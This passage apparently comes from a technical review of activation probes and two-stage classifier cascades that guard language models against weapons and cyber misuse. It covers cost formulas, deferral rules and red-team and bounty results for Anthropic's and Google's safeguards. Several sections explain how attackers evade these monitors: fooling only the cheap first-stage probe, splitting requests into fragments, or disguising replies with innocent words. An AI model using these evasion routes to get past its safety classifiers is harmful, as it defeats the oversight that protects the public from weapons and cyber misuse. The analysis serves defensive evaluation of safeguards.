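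The comparison isn't fully controlled, though. David and Fomin describe the MLP probe as an MLP at each position followed by pooling, but they don't specify the pooling rule, so part of the gain could come from the pooling. Leaving out a dataset is also an easier test than leaving out a jailbreak family, because another dataset may contain similar attacks. The published averages for these probes don't separate jailbreaks from injections or plain requests, and they don't show the share of attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

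Probes did worse under a stricter split that held out entire attack methods. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and trained linear, MLP and transformer probes on the same final-token vectors. They then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. On familiar methods, the probes were at least 70% accurate for all five monitored models and above 80% for three. On held-out methods, mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Linear and non-linear probes both did this poorly on every model except a Mistral model that had no specific safety training.

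These probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed rather than whether a request is harmful. This probably transfers less well to new attacks, because every prompt in the data has a harmful aim and the probe has to learn what makes a particular jailbreak work. Accuracy below chance would fit the cipher example, where a feature that indicates one thing under familiar attacks indicates the opposite under a new one. The MLP probes transferred better than linear ones between layers of the same model, but they were still unreliable on new attacks.

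*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) provides the most controlled comparison of scoring functions, though it studies a different shift, an update to the monitored model. It compares a linear probe with an MLP in nine test cases, using the same stored activations from the same layer. The MLP's AUROC changed by less than 0.008 in every case, so it ranked inputs about as well as before. But with the old threshold, the study's measure of drift reached a factor of two or more in seven cases for the MLP and eight for the linear probe. Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate to within a factor of two of its target in all nine cases for both probes. A developer who switches to an MLP would still need to reset the threshold after each update.

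## Experimental cascades: sending uncertain cases to a larger classifier

A probe that makes too many errors to block requests by itself can still select requests for a larger classifier to check. Oldfield and colleagues applied this idea inside one probe, which computes further terms only while its score is uncertain. A cascade can save much more computation when the next step is a whole language model. Anthropic's bioweapon study, the high-stakes study and the Gemini study all tested such cascades and found large savings. Their cascades send different cases to the next step, and none of the studies tested a cascade against an attacker trying to beat it.

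### One threshold or two

In a one-sided filter, the probe clears any text that scores below a threshold as harmless, and the larger classifier decides all the others.

Two-sided deferral uses a lower threshold $t_0$ and an upper threshold $t_1$. The system clears texts that score below $t_0$, flags those that score above $t_1$, and sends only those in between to the larger classifier.

The cost of either design is

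$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of running the probe on everything, $C_2$ is the cost of running the larger classifier on everything, and $f$ is the share of traffic that the probe passes on. Suppose the larger classifier adds 25% to the main model's computation and the probe adds 0.1%. If the probe passes on 5% of traffic, the cascade adds 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%, about an eighteenth of what the larger classifier would cost alone.

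The formula assumes that the texts passed on are of average length. If one prompt in 100 has 900,000 tokens and the others have 1,000, the long prompts make up 90% of all tokens. The EMA probe's false-positive rate on Gemini's long prompts is 13.55%. A probe that passes on that share of the long prompts and 1% of the short ones passes on 1.1% of all prompts but 12% of all tokens. False alarms on long inputs can therefore use up much of the saving.

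The one-sided filter also has a firm limit on detection. If the probe passes on a share $R_1$ of attacks and the larger classifier flags a share $R_2$ of those, the cascade catches

$$R = R_1 \times R_2 \le R_1$$

If the probe sends 80 of 100 attacks to the larger classifier, the cascade can catch at most 80, however good that classifier is. Two-sided deferral has a similar limit, because it misses attacks that score below $t_0$. It also limits how many false alarms the larger classifier can remove, since that classifier can't correct a harmless text that scores above $t_1$.

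Flagging the highest scores directly saves little computation on real traffic, where few texts score that high. If 0.1% of traffic scores above $t_1$, sending it to the larger classifier in the example would add only 0.025% to the main model's computation. An upper threshold is more useful for accuracy, because the probe may correctly flag some high-scoring attacks that the larger classifier would clear.

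### Anthropic's filter for bioweapon prompts

Cunningham and colleagues tested a one-sided filter. The second stage was always their strongest classifier, a full copy of the main model trained to recognise harmful prompts, so running it on every prompt would roughly double the computation. They tried different first stages, varied the share of prompts passed to the second stage, and measured log-space AUROC at each level of computation.

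With the EMA probe or the single retrained layer as the first stage, computation fell more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. The retrained layer generally did better, but the EMA probe did best when the cascade had to add less than 5% to the main model's computation. This follows mostly from the formula for the cascade's total computation, since a first stage that uses a lot of the allowed computation leaves little for the second.

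| First stage | Its own cost | Share of harmless prompts it can pass on within a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| EMA probe | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Smallest dedicated classifier | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| Next-smallest dedicated classifier | 2% | 3% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 0.75% |

The retrained layer ranks prompts better than the EMA probe, but to stay within this budget it needs a threshold high enough to clear more than 99% of harmless prompts, which also clears some attacks. The EMA probe can use a much lower threshold.

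The compute figures are illustrative, and the ranking near a 5% budget depends on them. The 4.25% apparently combines 3% for processing the suffix question with 1.25% for the extra layer. On prompts so long that the suffix adds negligible compute, the retrained layer could send 3.75% of harmless prompts to the larger classifier within the same budget, and the EMA probe's advantage might disappear.

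A one-sided filter can also do worse than the probe alone. If the threshold is so high that the probe sends very few prompts to the larger classifier, the cascade treats all the others as equally harmless and discards the probe's ranking of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest fixing this by either adding the probe's score to the larger classifier's or letting the probe also label some prompts as definitely harmful. The second option would turn the filter into two-sided deferral.

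### Deferring the cases nearest the median

Given a budget of $k$%, McKenzie and colleagues defer the texts whose scores are closest to the middle of the ranking.

1. Score all the texts with the probe and rank them.
2. Select the $k$% nearest the median. With $k = 20$, these are the texts between the 40th and 60th percentiles.
3. Run the larger classifier on the selected texts and average its score with the probe's.
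4. Keep the probe's score for all the others.

The band was centred on the median score rather than on 0.5 because the probes were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not correspond to a 50% chance of being high-stakes. The researchers also tried deferring the cases with the highest or lowest scores. For deferred cases, they tried replacing the probe's score with the larger classifier's, or taking the higher of the two, instead of averaging them. Median selection with averaging gave the most consistent results.

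Sending 40% of the texts to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave about the same mean AUROC as sending all of them. Cascades with the stronger classifiers typically matched those classifiers' performance using a half to a third of the compute. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B did worse than the probe, but combining the two did better than either alone. No cascade beat the best score of the strongest classifier, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, and adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B to the probe gave much worse results than the probe alone.

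The median rule suits these test sets because half the texts in each are high-stakes. If the probe ranks texts well, most high-stakes texts score above the median and most low-stakes texts below it, so most errors are near the median. If the top 10% were deferred instead, the larger classifier would mostly receive texts that the probe had already ranked correctly.

In ordinary traffic, the median is the score of a typical harmless conversation. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and all 100 score in the top 1%. With $k = 10$, the cascade sends the larger classifier 100,000 conversations from around the median, none of them harmful. The larger classifier can't correct the probe's false alarms either, because they are also in the top 1%. Deferring the top 1% instead would send a tenth as many conversations and include all the harmful ones.

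McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend median deferral for deployment, though for a different reason. They expect a real system to treat "high-stakes" as a reason for further checks, not as the final answer. They suggest that a deployed system could estimate the median from its most recent scores, but on real traffic even an accurately estimated median would be the wrong point for choosing which cases to defer.

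Median deferral can also make a correct result wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2026) gives an example from the same medical data, a report on a wrist scan that showed cysts and a partly torn ligament. The probe correctly scored the report as low-stakes, at 0.051. Although that score is fairly confident, it was the 24th closest to the median in a batch of 128, so it fell within a 20% budget, which covers about 25 texts. The larger classifier wrongly scored the report at almost 1.00. Averaging the two scores gives 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 would turn the correct answer into a false alarm.

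### Two thresholds in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues combine their rolling attention probe with a prompted Gemini model. Their simplest method sends Gemini every prompt whose score is within $\delta$ of the probe's decision threshold. In the more general method, they choose the two ends of this band, $t_0$ and $t_1$, separately, so it can extend further on one side of the threshold than the other.

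A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Flash was also a better second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the researchers understated Pro's cost by leaving out its reasoning tokens.

The paper labels the lowest-error cascade as deferring 8% of prompts, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same version. If all prompts cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and deferring 3% about a thirty-third, so neither matches the figure of one-fiftieth. That figure may describe a cheaper version that already beats Flash, or the deferred prompts may be shorter than average.

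The improvement over Flash is also uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the order of the methods. They calculate the cascade's error bars from an approximation that, at a deferral rate of 8%, weights the probe's error by 92% and Flash's by 8%:

$$0.92 \times 2.64\% + 0.08 \times 2.04\% \approx 2.59\%$$

This would be the cascade's error if it deferred prompts at random. It is higher than Flash's 2.04%, so the reported improvement depends entirely on deferring the right prompts. The approximation doesn't account for how prompts are chosen, so the error bars are themselves rough.

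A smaller problem is how the researchers chose the thresholds. They write that they set the thresholds on validation data, but also that they made the published curves by trying many thresholds and plotting the results on test data. The lowest point on each curve is therefore the best of many results on the same test prompts, so its error is probably slightly too low. The researchers consider this harmless because only one quantity varies along each curve.

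### Finding the thresholds

To find the best pair of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues first send every case to the larger classifier, then return cases to the probe from both ends of the ranking. Six invented cases show how this works.

| Case | Probe score | Truth | Flash's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | harmless | harmful (wrong) |
| B | −3 | harmless | harmless |
| C | −2 | harmful | harmful |
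| D | −1 | harmless | harmless |
| E | +1 | harmful | harmful |
| F | +3 | harmful | harmless (wrong) |

Flash makes two errors on these cases, A and F. The probe with a threshold of 0 makes one, because it misses C.

1. Defer all six cases. The cascade makes Flash's two errors.
2. Work up from the lowest score. Letting the probe clear A removes an error, and letting it clear B changes nothing. Clearing C would add an error, so stop.
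3. Work down from the highest score. Letting the probe flag F removes an error, and letting it flag E changes nothing. Flagging D would add an error, so stop.

Only C and D go to Flash, and the cascade makes no errors. The lower threshold can be anywhere between −3 and −2, and the upper one between −1 and +1. A symmetric band around 0 would have to reach down to −2 to include C, so it would also reach up to +2 and defer E for no benefit.

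The two ends don't affect each other until they meet, so the search can handle them separately. There are only 28 ways to split six cases into cleared, deferred and flagged groups, but about 50 million ways to split 10,000. Sorting the cases and adding up the changes from each end takes far less work than trying every split.

The lowest possible number of errors depends on how many cases the cascade defers:

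| Cases deferred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Deferring a fifth or sixth case raises the error because the probe classifies A and F correctly and Flash does not. In the Gemini cascades too, deferring more prompts beyond a certain point costs more and makes the result worse. That point differs between the language models. The real search also gives the errors different weights, so handing a case back to the probe reduces the weighted error more when Flash wrongly flags an ordinary coding question than when it misses an attack.

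A developer who can defer only one case on average could do better by choosing at random, with equal odds, between deferring both C and D and deferring nothing. This uses one call and makes half an error on average, while every fixed pair of thresholds that defers one case makes a full error. Kramár and colleagues show that the version with the lowest error never needs this randomness. They also point out that randomness could help an attacker, who can repeat a request until the random choice goes their way.

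### How a weaker classifier can improve a stronger one

Cunningham and colleagues also found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even though their filter can only remove flags. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors. To illustrate, suppose the larger classifier flags 1% of harmless texts and 90% of attacks, and a probe passes on 5% of harmless texts and 95% of attacks.

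| How the errors overlap | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier alone | 1% | 90% |
| Cascade, independent errors | 0.05% | 85.5% |
| Cascade, every false alarm shared | 1% | at most 90% |

If the probe's errors are independent of the larger classifier's, the probe removes 19 of every 20 false alarms and loses one attack in 20. The developer can then lower the larger classifier's threshold, which recovers some attacks and still leaves fewer false alarms than before. If both classifiers raise false alarms on the same texts, the probe removes none of them and can only lose attacks. A hard negative, such as a question about a pathogen's history, could easily mislead both.

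In the Gemini study, the probe and the second-stage classifier make different errors, even though the probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second stage is Flash itself. Judging by the gaps between their miss rates, the rolling attention probe was right and Flash wrong on at least 6.3% of attacks with known jailbreaks, while Flash was right and the probe wrong on at least 21.8% of story rewrites.

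A cascade benefits from these differences only if the probe's scores fall on the right side of its thresholds. A jailbreak that Flash misses has to score above $t_1$, because otherwise the cascade sends it to Flash, which misclassifies it. Flash can correct the probe's error on a story rewrite only if the rewrite scores above $t_0$, since Flash never receives anything below that.

### Attacks that make the probe confident

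An attacker who knows about the cascade only has to fool the probe, because a prompt that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that even a slightly worse first stage could give attackers a significant advantage if it is easier to attack. Their red-team prompts were written against a different safeguard, so they can't establish whether the probe gives attackers this advantage.

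Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of getting a low enough score from the probe and, independently, a 20% chance of getting past the larger classifier.

| System | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Larger classifier on everything | 20% |
| One-sided cascade | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% |
| Both on everything, either can block | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |

The cascade is weaker than the larger classifier alone because an attacker can get through by fooling either the first stage or the larger classifier. Running both classifiers on every input would be far safer, but it would save no compute and raise more false alarms. For a fixed amount of compute, the cascade can still be the better choice if it saves enough to run a stronger second stage, which is a use McKenzie and colleagues suggest.

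The objection is more serious the further attacks can push the score below the threshold. The Gemini results under the two weightings of missed attacks give a rough indication of how far that is. If the rolling attention probe came from the same training run under both weightings, about 27% of the story rewrites scored between its laxer and stricter thresholds, compared with only about 0.5% of ordinary short prompts. In that case, many of the rewrites were near the boundary, and deferring a little more traffic would have sent them to Flash.

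Those rewrites involved no feedback from the probe, whereas the adaptive attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* pushed every prompt well below a middle-layer probe's threshold. Deferring such prompts would require lowering $t_0$ so far that much of the harmless traffic would be deferred too.

Pona and colleagues show that a probe can be confidently wrong without any such optimisation. In one conversation, a user asks for the best way to damage someone's car, and the assistant explains how to force a tyre iron into the side of a tyre. The probe scored the conversation close to 0, while the larger classifier scored it close to 1. The conversation ranked 100th of 128 for deferral, and the median rule left the probe's wrong answer in place.

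Their remedy is to train another probe to predict how much the larger classifier would help. For a text whose correct label is $y$, the value of deferring is

$$\text{value} = P_{\text{large}}(y) - P_{\text{probe}}(y)$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The value was about +1.00 for the car conversation and −0.95 for the wrist scan. The extra probe reads the same activations as the first and has to estimate the value without knowing the label. It correctly deferred the car conversation and kept the original score for the scan.

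On four of the high-stakes datasets, with Gemma-3-27B as the larger classifier and a budget of 35%, this method beat median deferral by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. It also didn't need to use the whole budget. When the researchers replaced Gemma with a small model that was usually worse than the probe, their method identified the few texts where that model still helped, while the median rule kept calling it on texts where it didn't help.

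Part of the gain may come from better training data. The extra probe was trained on labelled texts from the development portions of the same four datasets, while the original probe was trained only on synthetic messages. A developer facing a new jailbreak has no such labelled texts. Both probes also use the same activations, so if neither has learned to recognise the attack, both can fail on it.

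### What distribution shift does to uncertainty

All these cascades rely on the probe's errors having recognisable scores, usually near a threshold. Unfamiliar inputs can break this pattern even if the probe still ranks them well. In the six-case example, suppose $t_0$ is −2.5 and a new jailbreak lowers the score of every prompt it is applied to by 3. Case C drops from −2 to −5, so the cascade clears it without sending it to Flash. Case E drops from +1 to −2 and still reaches Flash.

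With some probe designs, a cascade works less well on very long prompts. A plain attention probe, for example, gives long attacks and long harmless prompts almost the same score because of dilution. To catch the attacks, the cascade would have to defer nearly all long prompts to the larger classifier, and long prompts take the most compute to check.

McKenzie and colleagues checked their probes' calibration on each unfamiliar test set. The probes' scores were mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's judgments. Calibration was especially poor on Mental Health and MTS Dialog, though the small size of MTS Dialog probably explains part of its result. Scores that are too low are the dangerous kind of error in a one-sided filter, because the system clears low-scoring texts without further review.

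Studies of probes for other purposes give mixed evidence on whether this is typical. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would be correct. Attention-pooled probes separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that pooled the covariance of the activations (how their values vary together) separated them equally well and were much better calibrated. Two pooling rules with similar AUROCs can therefore differ in how well they work in a cascade with fixed thresholds.

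In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes that estimate a model's chance of answering correctly carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports more encouraging results for linear probes that estimate whether a language model's verdict on an answer is right. They beat the other methods on an unfamiliar benchmark, though their confidence estimates tended to be too cautious. In a cascade, that caution would mostly add expense by sending more cases than necessary to the larger classifier. None of these three studies tested inputs chosen to make the probe overconfident.

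Formal guarantees have the same weakness. Pona and colleagues set their deferral threshold with a statistical test that keeps the share of deferred texts within a chosen limit. For example, with 555 calibration texts, a limit of 20% and 90% confidence, the test accepts a threshold only if it defers at most 98 of the texts (17.7%). Another version can guarantee a minimum accuracy instead. But both guarantees hold only if new texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts, and a new jailbreak changes that distribution.

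A developer can measure part of the risk before deployment by leaving a family of jailbreaks out of the probe's training data and finding the share of those attacks that score below $t_0$. The cascade's miss rate on that family can't be lower than this share, however accurate the second stage is. None of the three cascade studies reports this share.

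## The cascade that guards Claude: deployment and red-teaming results

Unlike the three experimental cascades, Anthropic's production cascade faced people trying to break it, because the company offered bounties for doing so. The cascade guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is the last of four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

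### Why prompts and replies went to one classifier

In Anthropic's previous system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply without the prompt. Red-teamers evaded the first by splitting a request into fragments, as in the paper's code example. They evaded the second by having Claude disguise its reply, for instance by using innocent words for dangerous substances, so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt.

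Such disguises make the model worse at its task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers worry about the difference between the two attack scores because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

A single exchange classifier replaced the separate prompt and reply checks. It reads the prompt, then continually judges the reply in that context as Claude writes it. The old prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, could do this without new training. But a smaller model had been checking the replies, so the change raised the cost of the safeguards by about half. The paper's other two systems are meant to reduce that cost. The first is a cascade of two language models, and the second uses a probe as the first stage.

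### A final score that includes the probe

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is answering. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the filter for bioweapon prompts that Anthropic tested in 2025, the larger classifier alone decided every case it received. In this cascade, the probe still has slightly more than half the weight after escalation. The paper doesn't give the thresholds, so this invented example sets both thresholds at 0.

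| Probe's score | Classifier's score | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.45 | flagged |
| 2 | −4 | −0.70 | cleared |
| 4 | −2 | 1.30 | flagged against the classifier's verdict |
| −1 | would be 6 | would be 2.15 | cleared without escalation |

The third row could be an attack that only the probe detects, or a chemist's question that only the probe wrongly flags. The last row shows the usual weakness of a one-sided cascade, which weighting the scores doesn't remove.

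### The probe and the classifier on fixed attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of classifiers on the same 7,000 or so human red-team exchanges they had used for the probe alone. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did by itself. This combination also did better than a pair of language-model classifiers, which costs more to run.

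The researchers explain this by measuring how similarly the classifiers rank the exchanges, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two language models, so they conclude that the probe's errors overlap less with the Haiku classifier's.

A low correlation could also mean that the probe's scores are just noisier, but that is unlikely because the probe alone had beaten the smaller of the two language models. The reason for the difference is harder to establish. Anthropic writes that the probe "appears to see things the external classifier can't". But the probe also reads a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a separate classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might complement the Haiku one equally well. The researchers had such a classifier, but the published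 pairings don't include it.

The weights for each pair were chosen on the test exchanges, so the reported success rates are too low. The error is probably small, because each pair had only one number to tune and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

The researchers then ran this pair as a one-sided cascade, with the probe first. The cascade blocked more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used one-hundredth of the compute, which implies that only about 1% of exchanges reached the second stage. The production system escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so it uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on everything.

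### Where the savings came from

| System | Model it guarded | Cost, with the previous system at 100% | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

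Replacing the first-stage language model with a probe cut the cascade's cost about eightfold, and nearly all of that reduction comes from a cheaper first stage and a lower escalation rate. In the older cascade, the first stage cost a third as much as the second and ran on all traffic, while the second ran on about 10% of it. The total was 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the new total is about 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower.

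The 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software account for a factor of three, and would have reduced computation even without a cascade. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a main model that uses less computation, because the Haiku classifier uses the same amount either way.

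### A month of shadow deployment

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the cascade on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores live traffic but doesn't act on the scores. The cascade flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the cascade would flag 500, so the combined score cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated.

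Anthropic's summary calls this "one month of deployment" and describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The paper's figure, however, includes every flagged query, harmful or not. Since attacks are rare, most of the flags could well be false alarms, but the rate is only an upper limit on false alarms. It doesn't show how many attacks were missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

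The same summary reports an 87% drop in refusals from the first published system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. Anthropic's later version of that design, in the first row of the table, had a rate of 0.073%, and the production cascade refuses about a third less than that. The two systems in between refused less than the production cascade does. The probe's clear advantage is that it uses less compute. These comparisons are loose because the systems guarded different models and saw different traffic.

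Real traffic presumably includes some very long conversations, the kind of input that made Gemini's probes raise false alarms. The overall rate of 0.05% doesn't show whether such conversations also cause false alarms in this cascade. If one exchange in 10,000 were extremely long and the cascade flagged all of them, they would account for a fifth of that rate.

### What the red-teamers found

Red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get Claude to answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got Claude to answer at least six with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the production cascade. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work.

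Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight questions. But the paper's introduction defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, so an attack that works on six or seven of the eight would arguably qualify.

The paper ranks the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but the counts are so small that chance could explain much of the ranking. The ranges below are 95% intervals that treat the attempts as independent.

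| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four ranges overlap. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, red-teamers would find at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the last system about 15% of the time. For the last two systems, the corresponding chance is about 50%, so these results provide almost no evidence that replacing the first language model with a probe made the system harder to break. They also show no sign that the change made the system easier to break, which matters because the probe uses much less compute.

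The evidence for exchange classifiers is stronger. The three systems that use them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a split this favourable would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. All of these comparisons understate the uncertainty, because one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and those attempts are not independent.

The conditions also changed between the campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of guarded model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The bounty terms may matter more. For the two cascades, Anthropic made several changes:

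- It gave red-teamers free access, which could encourage more attempts and so lower the rate per attempt.
- It supplied sample questions with their grading rubrics, which helps attackers.
- It replaced four of the eight target questions.
- It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so some people may not have bothered to submit those.

These changes push the measured rate in different directions, and nobody can work out their net effect from the published counts.

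The discovery times are also hard to interpret. The paper reports that the production cascade had the longest time to a first vulnerability, at 30 hours. Because it had only one vulnerability, that time is also its average, whereas a system with 13 has 13 chances for one to be found quickly. The cascade of two language models had a slightly longer average, at 33 hours.

A bounty can also miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. In the bounty for the cascade of two language models, no participant found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers also report that bugs in the software around the classifiers created effective jailbreaks during development, and no improvement to a probe or a classifier would stop those.

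### Which developers now use probes

By mid-2026, Anthropic was using the same two-stage design against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a language-model classifier that decides the escalated cases "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the same arrangement.

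| Developer | What it says is in use | What it has published about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | probe and Haiku 4.5 classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shadow deployment and human red-teaming |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | probe and language-model classifier on Fable 5 and Opus 5 | red-teaming, partly on a stand-in model |
| Google, cyberattacks | probes on user-facing versions of Gemini | tests on prepared datasets |
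| OpenAI, biology | a fast topic classifier, then a costlier one | not covered here |

Google's entry is based on the January 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues. They call the deployment successful but don't report a flag rate from live traffic or what happens when a probe flags a user's prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's system from two of its 2025 system cards. The first tier passes only texts about biology to a check that uses more compute. The description they quote calls this tier a "topical classifier model" but doesn't specify whether it reads activations, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI uses probes. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, this one filters by topic, so it escalates every biology student's question. But an attacker has to hide the subject to get past it, which may be harder than hiding the intent.

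The 0.05% flag rate doesn't apply to Anthropic's cyber safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", blocking some harmless security work to let fewer dangerous requests through. On most interfaces, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a refusal. Users are also told about the switch, according to The Hacker News (2026). For Opus 5, Anthropic narrowed the blocking again and allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

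Anthropic also weighted the training data for these classifiers towards long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, so it has addressed length at least partly through training. When Fable 5 attempted to build exploits for a browser engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. This took an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had often done a good deal of work before it was flagged. These were openly offensive cyber tasks, and nobody was trying to evade the safeguards.

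### Tests of the newer safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before release. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got Claude to answer single harmful questions. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute calls these results interim and warns against using the times to compare safeguards.

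The results of a public bounty look much better. By 5 June, it had received about 100,000 attempts, representing roughly 1,000 hours of work, which produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. But participants were attacking Opus 4.8, which was guarded by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data as Fable 5's probe. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

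Anthropic points out that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. That may be why the institute, which used both automated and manual methods, got further in a few days. Even ignoring these restrictions, finding no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 30 per million.

Anthropic's internal attacker is a language model that can send up to 400 messages and rewind after a block, advantages that bounty participants did not have. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. However, Anthropic used attacks from its automated red-teamers to help train the classifiers. If the test attacks resemble those, the 5% measures performance on fairly familiar misuse.

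All these tests measure the whole defence, including Claude's own refusals, so they can't show how well the probe works. For each successful attack, Anthropic could report whether the probe had escalated it. If most never reached the second stage, a better probe or a lower escalation threshold would help. If most did reach it, Anthropic would need to improve the classifier there or change the weights in the final score.

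Outside testers under contract to Anthropic still occasionally get past Claude's safeguards. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The company used custom software and repeated attempts, and took five days to adapt an attack it had developed against an earlier version. Anthropic reports that in roughly 100 hours on Opus 5, the same company completed one of the test tasks, using a method that probably won't work on others.
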